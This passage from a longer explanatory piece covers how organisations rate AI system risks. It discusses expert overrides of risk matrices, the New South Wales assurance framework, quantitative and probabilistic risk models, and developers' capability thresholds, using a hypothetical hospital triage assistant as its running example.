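| 55 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 56.2 |

The same expert now improves the results slightly. So the probation studies show that experts do badly against a good tool, not that overriding an untested matrix makes it less accurate. A hospital that doesn't know how good its tool is can't tell which row of the table applies. If the second row applies, the hospital should work on better ratings, because it will still be wrong 44 times in 100 even with helpful overrides.

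Accuracy also isn't the only test of a rule that can only raise levels, because an unnecessary review usually does far less harm than a missed disaster. The AUC treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. But going by the probation figures, extra caution is worthwhile only if the risks whose levels the expert raises are worse than the ones left alone. If they are no worse, the hospital would do as well choosing systems to review by lottery, and better choosing those whose estimates are closest to the High threshold.

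The finding about officers' reasons is probably the most transferable. In the 2020 study, over half of the reasons for discretionary overrides cited factors the tool had already scored, such as drug use and criminal record. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues suggest that officers thought the tool gave these factors too little weight. The overrides therefore counted the same facts twice, and the supervisors who had to review them approved them. The hospital's panel could easily approve such overrides too if it only asks whether a reason sounds serious. It needs to see what the raters considered so that it can check whether the reason is new.

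Other officers raised a level because the person would take more work, such as when a court had ordered location monitoring. In *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of 15,744 people convicted in Quebec, overrides were rare and seemed to come from a perceived mismatch between predicting a risk and managing it. An officer who wants to see someone more often may raise the predicted risk because a higher level brings more visits. A hospital can avoid this by letting its head of patient safety order an extra safeguard, such as a monthly check of the assistant's mistakes, without changing the risk level.

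Despite their results, Cohen and colleagues advise against banning overrides. Officers who can't change a level might ignore it, or adjust the underlying scores until they get the level they want. Adjusting the scores would be especially easy with a risk matrix, where moving one estimate across a boundary is enough. Nobody may notice that change, while an open override at least leaves a record.

### Measuring an organisation's own overrides

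The international Basel rules require banks that rate borrowers with their own models to identify overrides and track separately how the overridden ratings perform. Hospitals have no such duty, but a health authority could do something similar. Suppose it oversees ten hospitals that have adopted the override rule, and each rates 40 serious AI risks a year. Their heads of patient safety raise 40 of the 400 ratings.

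That is a rate of 10%. According to Cohen and colleagues, developers of probation tools have suggested a ceiling of 10%, or even 2–3%, but nobody has worked out an ideal rate. A strict ceiling makes little sense for a single hospital, which would reach 3% with its second override of the year and might then ignore a case that really needed one. The rate is more useful as a warning. If it climbs from 10% to 25%, either the systems have become more dangerous or the ratings are no longer credible.

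Differences in override counts between hospitals are hard to interpret. A reviewer who sees 40 ratings and has a 10% chance of raising each one will make between one and eight overrides about 97% of the time, so two overrides at one hospital and seven at another could easily be luck. The difference could also arise because the hospitals buy different systems, for example if one buys diagnostic tools and the other mostly buys scheduling software.

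The same caution applies to differences in overrides between groups of people. Riley (2024) cites evidence that judges' overrides of pretrial risk scores more often favour white defendants and punish Black and Latino ones. In the 2016 federal study, officers overrode 11.1% of white people's ratings and 6.4% of Black people's, almost always upwards. Much of that gap came from overrides that policy sets out for specific categories of people. The rates of discretionary overrides were close, at 3.1% and 2.8%. An authority should therefore compare overrides of the same type before it concludes that reviewers treat groups differently. For AI systems, it could check whether reviewers raise ratings as readily when the patients at risk are prisoners or speak little English as they do for other patients.

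The hospital's rule doesn't allow anyone to lower a level, but direction still matters because people can get the same result by lowering an estimate. The authority can look for estimates that bunch just below a threshold. Suppose a risk becomes High at 0.05 deaths a year, and 17 of the 20 risks with estimates between 0.04 and 0.06 fall below that threshold. If estimates were equally likely to land on either side, 17 or more would fall below it only about once in 800 times. In that case, the authority should ask to see earlier drafts of the forms.

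The hospitals should sort the reasons for overrides into a few types: a new fact, a fact that the raters had already counted, a wish for more safeguards, and general unease. They should use the written explanation rather than the box the reviewer ticked, because the two can differ. Cohen and colleagues analysed the text of 3,121 overrides that officers had labelled discretionary and found that 45% belonged under the policy for specific groups.

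When experts keep giving the same reason for overrides, that reason should become part of the rating. If a quarter of overrides are made because the supplier can change the model without notice, the form should include a question about that. Hanson and Harris's team did this with one of their scales after finding that an officer had given a man with eight boy victims a score of zero for deviant sexual interests. They set a minimum score based on the number of past victims, so officers could no longer overlook them. The item's AUC for predicting new sexual crimes rose only from 0.56 to 0.58, on the same data that had suggested the change.

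The best check on the reviewers themselves is a blind second rating. The authority takes the 40 overridden risks and 40 others, removes any sign of what the first reviewer decided, and gives the files to an expert from another hospital. The files should contain only what people knew at the time. Including risks that nobody overrode is essential, because otherwise the second expert would know that every file had worried somebody. The results might look like this:

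| First reviewer's decision | Second expert would raise | Second expert would not |
|---|---|---|
| Raised (40 files) | 24 | 16 |
| Left alone (40 files) | 6 | 34 |

The second expert would raise the ratings for 60% of the first group and 15% of the second, so both experts are clearly responding to something in the files. If the figures had been 20% and 15%, the overrides would be close to arbitrary.

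Even the better result is less reassuring across all 400 risks. The second expert would also raise 15% of the 360 risks that the first reviewers left alone, or 54 more. That makes about 78 in total, of which only 24 match the first reviewers' 40. Most of the disagreement is about risks the first reviewers left alone, so an authority that examined only its overrides would miss it.

### Why deaths are too rare to settle the question

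A single hospital cannot realistically test its overrides against later deaths, because the deaths are too rare. Suppose an override is justified because a system rated at 0.025 deaths a year really causes 0.1. Even at that higher rate, the hospital would have to wait 30 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one death.

Ruling out danger takes longer. If a hospital runs a system for n years without a death, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n deaths per year. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 would take 60 years without a death. Ten hospitals could accumulate those 60 years in six if they all used the same system in the same way, but the supplier would probably replace the model several times before then.

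Telling a rate of 0.025 deaths per hospital-year from a rate of 0.1 takes about 55 hospital-years of use. The authority would treat four or more deaths in that period as a sign of the higher rate. That many deaths would occur about 5% of the time at the lower rate and about 80% of the time at the higher one. No authority should test its reviewers this way, because the test can't indicate the higher rate until four patients have died.

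Probation researchers had far more outcomes to work with, and even they ran short when they looked at rare ones. Police arrested 18.9% of the people in the 2020 federal study within two years. But Hanson and Harris's team collected 7,050 short-term assessments, and only 17 of them came within 45 days before a new sexual crime.

A successful override also prevents the incidents that would have shown it was right. The hospital doesn't use the assistant on patients while a risk is rated High, so an assistant whose rating is raised to High causes no deaths, whether or not it was dangerous. If the override leads to a new safeguard instead, the safeguard may be the reason the system has no incidents. Someone who compared only incidents could conclude that the head of patient safety keeps raising the ratings of safe systems.

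Hospital staff can learn much faster by counting the mistakes that can lead to deaths than by counting deaths. At the assistant's usual miss rate of 1 in 50, a test on 200 past emergencies should produce about four misses. At four times that rate, it should produce about 16. If staff treated nine or more misses as a warning, they would get a false alarm only about 2% of the time and would detect the worse system about 98% of the time. Detecting the same fourfold difference by counting deaths takes 55 hospital-years. Staff can also run the test on past emergencies before the assistant is used with patients.

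The hospital assumes that one in 40 missed patients will die, so counting misses is a good substitute for counting deaths only if that rate stays the same. If a new model misses fewer patients overall but more heart attacks, the count improves while patients become less safe. The test should therefore also record which conditions the assistant missed.

None of this tests the reviewer's judgement directly, but the authority could do so by writing practice files with known answers. Suppose it gives each head of patient safety 20 files. Five contain a decisive fact that the ratings leave out, and 15 contain something alarming that the raters had already counted or that doesn't affect the risk. A reviewer who raises four of the five and three of the 15 has caught 80% of the real problems and raised 20% of the false alarms.

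Decisive facts are much less common in real files. If two real files in 100 contain one, a reviewer with those scores would raise about 1.6 of the two and 19.6 of the other 98, so roughly one override in 13 would be justified.

Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of a review. At £20,000 each, the 21 or so reviews would cost about £424,000. If a decisive fact means a 4% chance of a £10 million loss that a review would prevent, the 1.6 justified overrides would save an expected £640,000, so the reviewer would be worth listening to despite being wrong 12 times out of 13. But if each review also kept a useful system from patients for two weeks, losing the £77,000 in benefit estimated earlier, the total cost would rise to about £2 million. The authority would then do better to add the two or three decisive facts to the form and have the raters check for them every time.

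## Choosing between a matrix, fixed rules and a quantitative model

If experts keep overriding ratings for the same few reasons, an organisation can turn those reasons into questions on its form. The Australian state of New South Wales went much further in late January 2026, when it launched a framework under which public servants no longer rate the risk of an AI system themselves. They answer questions about the system, and a spreadsheet calculates the risk level (Issa, 2026, *AI, But Make It Responsible*).

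Fixed rules like these are one alternative to a risk matrix. Another is a quantitative model, which estimates how often each kind of harm will happen and how uncertain that estimate is.

### Sixteen questions in New South Wales

Under the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022), project teams rated risk factors, such as unintended bias or too little human oversight, from "very low" to "very high". The ratings determined whether a project went ahead, added safeguards or stopped. If a team couldn't answer a question but went ahead anyway, the unanswered question counted as a midrange risk.

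These ratings depended heavily on the team's judgment. The general form had one box to tick for each factor, so assessors had to weigh likelihood against severity in their heads. The guidance also supported two different ratings for a system like the hospital's assistant. It placed AI that makes recommendations for a person to act on, "with some potential for harm", at midrange, but described AI that uses live data to recommend a decision that adversely affects someone as probably high or very high.

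The old form took more than 40 hours, an adviser in the state's Office for AI told Digital NSW, and the new one takes 15 minutes. The new form has 16 questions about, for example, how autonomous the system is, what data it uses and what decisions it influences. Agencies complete a longer second part only for higher-risk systems.

The national science agency helped to design and test the scoring. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* describes four layers:

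| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic risk | Treats a use as high-risk by default if it involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or if the harm could be irreversible |
| Pattern matching | Flags dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress |
| Safety net | Catches high risks that the other rules may have missed |
| Scoring | Adds up points and flags cases where the total disagrees with the other layers |

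The framework also lists 32 critical uses, including health diagnosis, so the hospital's assistant would almost certainly count as high-risk before anyone looked at how many emergencies it misses.

CSIRO distinguishes this intrinsic risk, which comes with the task whether a person or a machine does it, from design risk, which an agency can reduce by building the system differently. The two are hard to separate in practice. Digital NSW describes the 16 questions as a measure of intrinsic risk, but they cover autonomy and data, which CSIRO counts as design choices.

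An agency can't choose its own risk level or skip the safeguards that come with it. The NSW Government's launch statement, *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. It is high-risk, so the agency needs a privacy assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and a referral to the state's AI Review Committee. The 2022 framework listed a "public facing chatbot" as midrange. The two chatbots may not be identical, but officials can move a system up a level by rewriting the rules, without new evidence that it causes harm.

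The state tightened the system mid-year. Agencies must now register every AI use on a central platform and complete the assessment if registration shows that they need it (Gliddon, 2026, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*). They must also reassess a use whenever its risk, context or functionality changes (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). That should cover a supplier replacing the underlying model, if the agency notices the change.

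### The test on 2,400 use cases

CSIRO tested the scoring on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Twenty of these were reference cases with a known risk level, taken from real government projects, examples in the EU AI Act and databases of AI incidents. CSIRO reports that the framework consistently picked out the high-risk cases and matched the expected results.

The paper gives no error rate and doesn't explain how anyone judged the cases outside the 20. Even if the framework got all 20 right, its true error rate on similar cases could be as high as about 14%. It could be higher still, because the designers drew on the EU AI Act and incident databases when they wrote the rules. Testing the rules on examples from the same sources partly checks whether the designers copied those sources correctly.

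The test also can't show whether systems rated high go on to hurt more people than systems rated low, because it compared the framework's levels with the levels that experts expected. The probation tools had passed a test of whether their ratings predicted outcomes before researchers studied how overrides affected them.

CSIRO's summary also doesn't include an agreement statistic. Two officials who give the same 16 answers will always get the same level, which is an advantage over a matrix, but they may answer differently. One could call the hospital's assistant autonomous because it sorts patients by itself, while the other could disagree because nurses check its results. To find out how often this happens, the state could have pairs of officials fill in the form separately for the same systems. An official who dislikes the result can also change a borderline answer, much as an assessor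 can adjust a likelihood estimate.

Fixed rules have a more basic limit, because they classify a system by its use and don't measure its risk. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a label such as "healthcare" helps an assessor find the right questions but not answer them for a particular system. When the hospital had two nurses check the assistant's verdicts, expected deaths from missed emergencies fell from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, but under a list of critical uses the assistant would be high-risk both before and after. Such a list is adequate for deciding which systems deserve a careful review, but it doesn't help the hospital decide whether the second nurse is worth the money.

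The British government published a toolkit built around self-rated risk eight months after New South Wales dropped the approach. The two governments were partly solving different problems. New South Wales wanted to sort many systems quickly and send the worst to a committee. British teams keep a list of risks within one project, including budget overruns and staff morale, and have to track whether their safeguards are working. A list of critical uses wouldn't help them rank a budget overrun against a data leak. A department could reasonably use fixed questions to sort its systems and a matrix to manage the risks of each, though nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same systems.

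### Building a quantitative model

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues divide risk modelling into building scenarios and estimating their risk. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation that promotes quantitative methods for AI.

A scenario is a chain of events from a hazard to a harm. Analysts can build one with an event tree, which starts from one event and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. They can also use a fault tree, which starts from the harm and traces back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the hospital's assistant to cause a death, it has to mark an emergency as routine, both nurses have to overlook the mistake, and the delay has to kill the patient.

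The team then estimates each step, with a range that it is 90% sure contains the true value:

| Step | Best estimate | 90% range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a year | 200 | Treated as fixed | Hospital records |
| The assistant marks one as routine | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 | Test on past emergencies |
| Both nurses overlook it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 5 | Short trial |
| The delay kills the patient | 1 in 40 | 1 in 120 to 1 in 13 | Clinicians' judgement |

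Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.01 deaths a year. To include the uncertainty, the team can run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each step, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. Values near the best estimate come up more often than values at the edges. Suppose each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and an error in one says nothing about errors in the others. The results are:

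| Result | Deaths a year from missed emergencies |
|---|---|
| 5% of runs are below | 0.002 |
| Middle run | 0.010 |
| Average of all runs | 0.015 |
| 5% of runs are above | 0.044 |

The average is 50% higher than the product of the best estimates because the runs where several things go badly raise it.

By the hospital's own thresholds, this risk is Medium. In the British toolkit it is "rare" and "catastrophic", which scores 5. The simulation also shows that false alarms and outages add another 0.023 deaths a year, and that the total passes 0.05, the threshold for High, in about 13% of runs. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the last step, so the hospital would learn more by studying what happens to patients after a delay than by testing the assistant again.

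The 13% figure holds only if the errors are unrelated. If the same overoptimism affected the team's estimates for every step, the chance of passing the threshold is closer to 26%. Touzet and colleagues recommend methods that represent such links explicitly, including Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probability of one event depends on others.

The fault tree may also turn up a worse version of the faulty update that makes the assistant miss every emergency for three months. If the update also dropped those patients from the nurses' checklist, one failure would defeat every safeguard. At a chance of 1% a year and an average of 1.25 deaths each time, this adds 0.0125 expected deaths a year. That is close to the 0.015 from ordinary misses, but the deaths would arrive very differently:

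| Deaths in one year | From ordinary misses | From a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| At least two | 0.02% | 0.36% |

Ordinary misses are more likely than a faulty update to cause a single death, but a faulty update is about 15 times as likely to kill two or more people in a year. If the hospital rated the two risks by expected deaths alone, both would be Medium.

Touzet and colleagues reproduce the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's six levels for describing uncertainty. At level 0 the analyst has only identified the hazard, and at level 1 they have worked out the worst case. The hospital's 0.01 is a point estimate, which is level 3. At level 4 the analyst tabulates the chance of at least one death, at least two and so on, which can be plotted as a curve. At level 5 they draw several of these curves, for example one for each clinician, to show how far the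 experts disagree.

### Numbers built on guesses

The model now puts the hospital's total at 0.015 + 0.0125 + 0.023, or just over 0.05 deaths a year. That makes the assistant High, and it would have to stop seeing patients. But if the chance of a faulty update is 0.5% instead of 1%, the total is 0.044 and the assistant is Medium. Nobody at the hospital can tell 0.5% from 1%, so the rating depends on a guess.

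The main objection to quantitative models of AI risk is that records of past failures are scarce and laboratory tests may not match what happens in use. Touzet and colleagues accept that numerical estimates aren't necessarily more accurate than verbal ones, and warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Convenient assumptions can also mislead. A model of phishing attacks that treats each attempt as independent will understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures.

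The usual reply is that a matrix rests on the same guesses but hides them. A team that chooses Medium without considering faulty updates has in effect assumed that the chance of one is zero. Once the 1% is written down, somebody can challenge it, and the hospital can ask the supplier how often its updates have failed.

A number can also change gradually as evidence arrives. Suppose the clinicians' estimate that 1 in 40 delayed patients dies deserves about as much weight as an observation of one death among 40 patients. The hospital then finds records of 100 similar delays, with five deaths. Combining the two, a simple case of Bayesian updating, gives six deaths in 140 patients, or about 1 in 23, and every figure that depends on this step rises by about 70%. On a matrix, the same discovery might not move the risk to a different cell.

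The reply is right about the guesses, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions with a model. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. Those industries introduced many other safety measures, and their engineers could count how often a valve or a pump failed. A model also takes far longer to build than a matrix takes to fill in, and it can just as easily leave out the most important scenario.

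The hospital can avoid some of the false precision by reporting "about 0.05 deaths a year, and the rating depends on how often updates fail" instead of 0.0504. This wording is also more useful than a rating of High.

### A probabilistic method that ends in a table

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to offer the benefits of a quantitative model without claiming precise numbers. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. In the AI version, assessors go through a long list covering a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and its access to the outside world. For each item, they write scenarios in which it leads to serious harm.

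They then break each scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. In a simple case:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

If these are 50%, 10% and 2%, the chance of harm is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A fixed table converts each of the 54 combinations into a risk level from 0 to 9.

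So the method produces a risk matrix, but a better one than most, because its likelihood scale reaches far below the British toolkit's 5% and assessors have to record their steps, evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would give false precision. The drawback is some range compression, since two scenarios in the same band can still differ several-fold.

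The method's rules for combining ratings are cautious. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, it uses the highest well-justified estimate, and the system's overall level is the highest level of any scenario. A more thorough search will find more scenarios, which can raise the overall level but never lower it, so a thorough assessment can make a system look worse than a hasty one would. The method partly deals with this by giving each assessment a code that shows its depth, so readers can compare assessments of similar depth.

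Wisakanto and colleagues built the method into a spreadsheet. When they described it, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. They don't report whether separate teams using it reached similar levels.

### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Companies that build the most advanced models seldom publish estimates of this kind. Most of their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards or hold a model back. One example is the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

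Thresholds are practical because a company can test a model's abilities before release, whereas it can't observe who will misuse the model, how hard they will try or how well their targets will defend themselves. A company that uses thresholds also doesn't need to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable, a question that Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers and the public.

A model's capabilities create risk, but the size of that risk also depends on who can use the model. Suppose two companies have models with identical scores on a test of hacking skill. One offers its model to 1,000 vetted customers and the other to a million people. If 1 user in 100,000 attempts a serious attack and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, the first company should expect 0.0001 successful attacks and the second 0.1. The second risk is 1,000 times as large, and vetting probably widens the gap, but both models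 fall on the same side of any threshold based on the test score.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that published estimates are largely limited to such test scores, which belong at the start of a risk model and can't replace its result. They describe a 2025 study, led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, that shows one way to connect the scores to the result. Researchers showed cybersecurity experts progressively harder tasks that a language model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with access to that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The answers are still expert judgements, but each is tied to a test result, so a company could revise its estimate when a new model solves harder tasks.

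Some companies also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues see these as a useful addition to risk models but a poor substitute for them. People trying to show that a system is safe look for enough evidence to support that claim and may never explore how the system could fail.

When developers describe likelihood, they mostly use words. Cohere's tiers, for instance, run from low to very high. By using a word, a company avoids having to defend a number that it has little data to support. But "low" on its own could mean one chance in 20 or one in a million, over a month or the model's lifetime, so no later event could show that the rating was wrong.

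Reviews of the frameworks have found few stated probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that the frameworks typically lack numerical risk limits, and even the developer that Stelling and colleagues scored highest did poorly on defining how much risk it would accept. NVIDIA scores risk from 1 to 64, but the score isn't a probability. In the version that Stelling and colleagues quote, engineers multiply a hazard's frequency by two sums: its duration plus its speed of onset, and its detectability plus its predictability. The formula has no separate term for how many people would be hurt.

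### Matching the tool to the decision

Organisations can use more than one of these tools. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. The hospital could do the same by having a nurse immediately see anyone who reports chest pain, whatever the assistant's verdict. That safeguard wouldn't depend on an estimate of the miss rate.

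The number of systems often determines which method to use first. Suppose a health authority has 300 AI systems. At 40 hours each, the old New South Wales form would take 12,000 hours, or about seven people's work for a year. At 15 minutes each, the new form would take 75 hours. If it flags 30 systems and the authority spends 40 hours modelling each, the whole job takes 1,275 hours. This saves most of the time but relies heavily on the form's questions to identify dangerous systems. Even a perfect score on CSIRO's 20 reference cases wouldn't rule out a miss rate of 14%, which would leave about one dangerous system in seven without further attention. The authority should therefore fully assess a random sample of the systems that the questions rate low.

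| Situation | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of systems and minutes for each | Fixed questions, with full checks on a sample of those rated low |
| One project with dozens of different risks, an afternoon to discuss them, and no severe or irreversible harm | Risk matrix |
| Possible deaths, useful test results and several weeks | Quantitative model |
| Possible deaths and almost no data | Model with wide ranges, fixed safeguards and a small supervised trial |
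| Many sites that depend on one AI model | One model of the shared failures, built by whoever oversees the sites |
| Possible deaths and a decision due today | Risk matrix with a minimum level, until there is time for a model |

A matrix is good enough for sorting risks when a mistake only changes the order in which people review them. People can also base a decision on it if every plausible estimate would lead to the same action. For example, a department considering a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes doesn't need to know whether the risk of an embarrassing title is 5% or 30%, because it would use the tool either way.

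A risk matrix shouldn't settle a decision when a severe harm is in the lowest likelihood band, since "rare" may cover both a risk worth ignoring and one worth stopping a project for. It also shouldn't settle a decision when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, as they do at the hospital, or when one failure could hit many sites at once. If the people who did the rating also want the project to go ahead, an outsider should check the evidence, whichever tool they used.

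A matrix can still be useful alongside a model. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, a framework from 2026, combines an ordinal risk rating with a modelled loss, vetoes and mandatory controls. In one worked example, a system handles 1,644 cases a day, but staff can review only 600. The modelled loss is $827,820, above the risk appetite of $300,000, so the team has to redesign the system. If there is too little evidence to judge the risk and nothing else has failed, the team extends the pilot.

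Neither a matrix nor a list of critical uses measures what people lose if a system is switched off. The hospital's assistant might save 0.2 lives a year, and the model estimates that it causes about 0.05 deaths. If the hospital stops using it because the total has just reached High, it should expect about 0.15 more deaths a year. The hospital could still refuse to use the assistant if it thinks a death caused by its own software is more than four times as bad as a death it failed to prevent. But its board would have to state that judgment, whereas a rating of High would let the board reject the assistant without making it.
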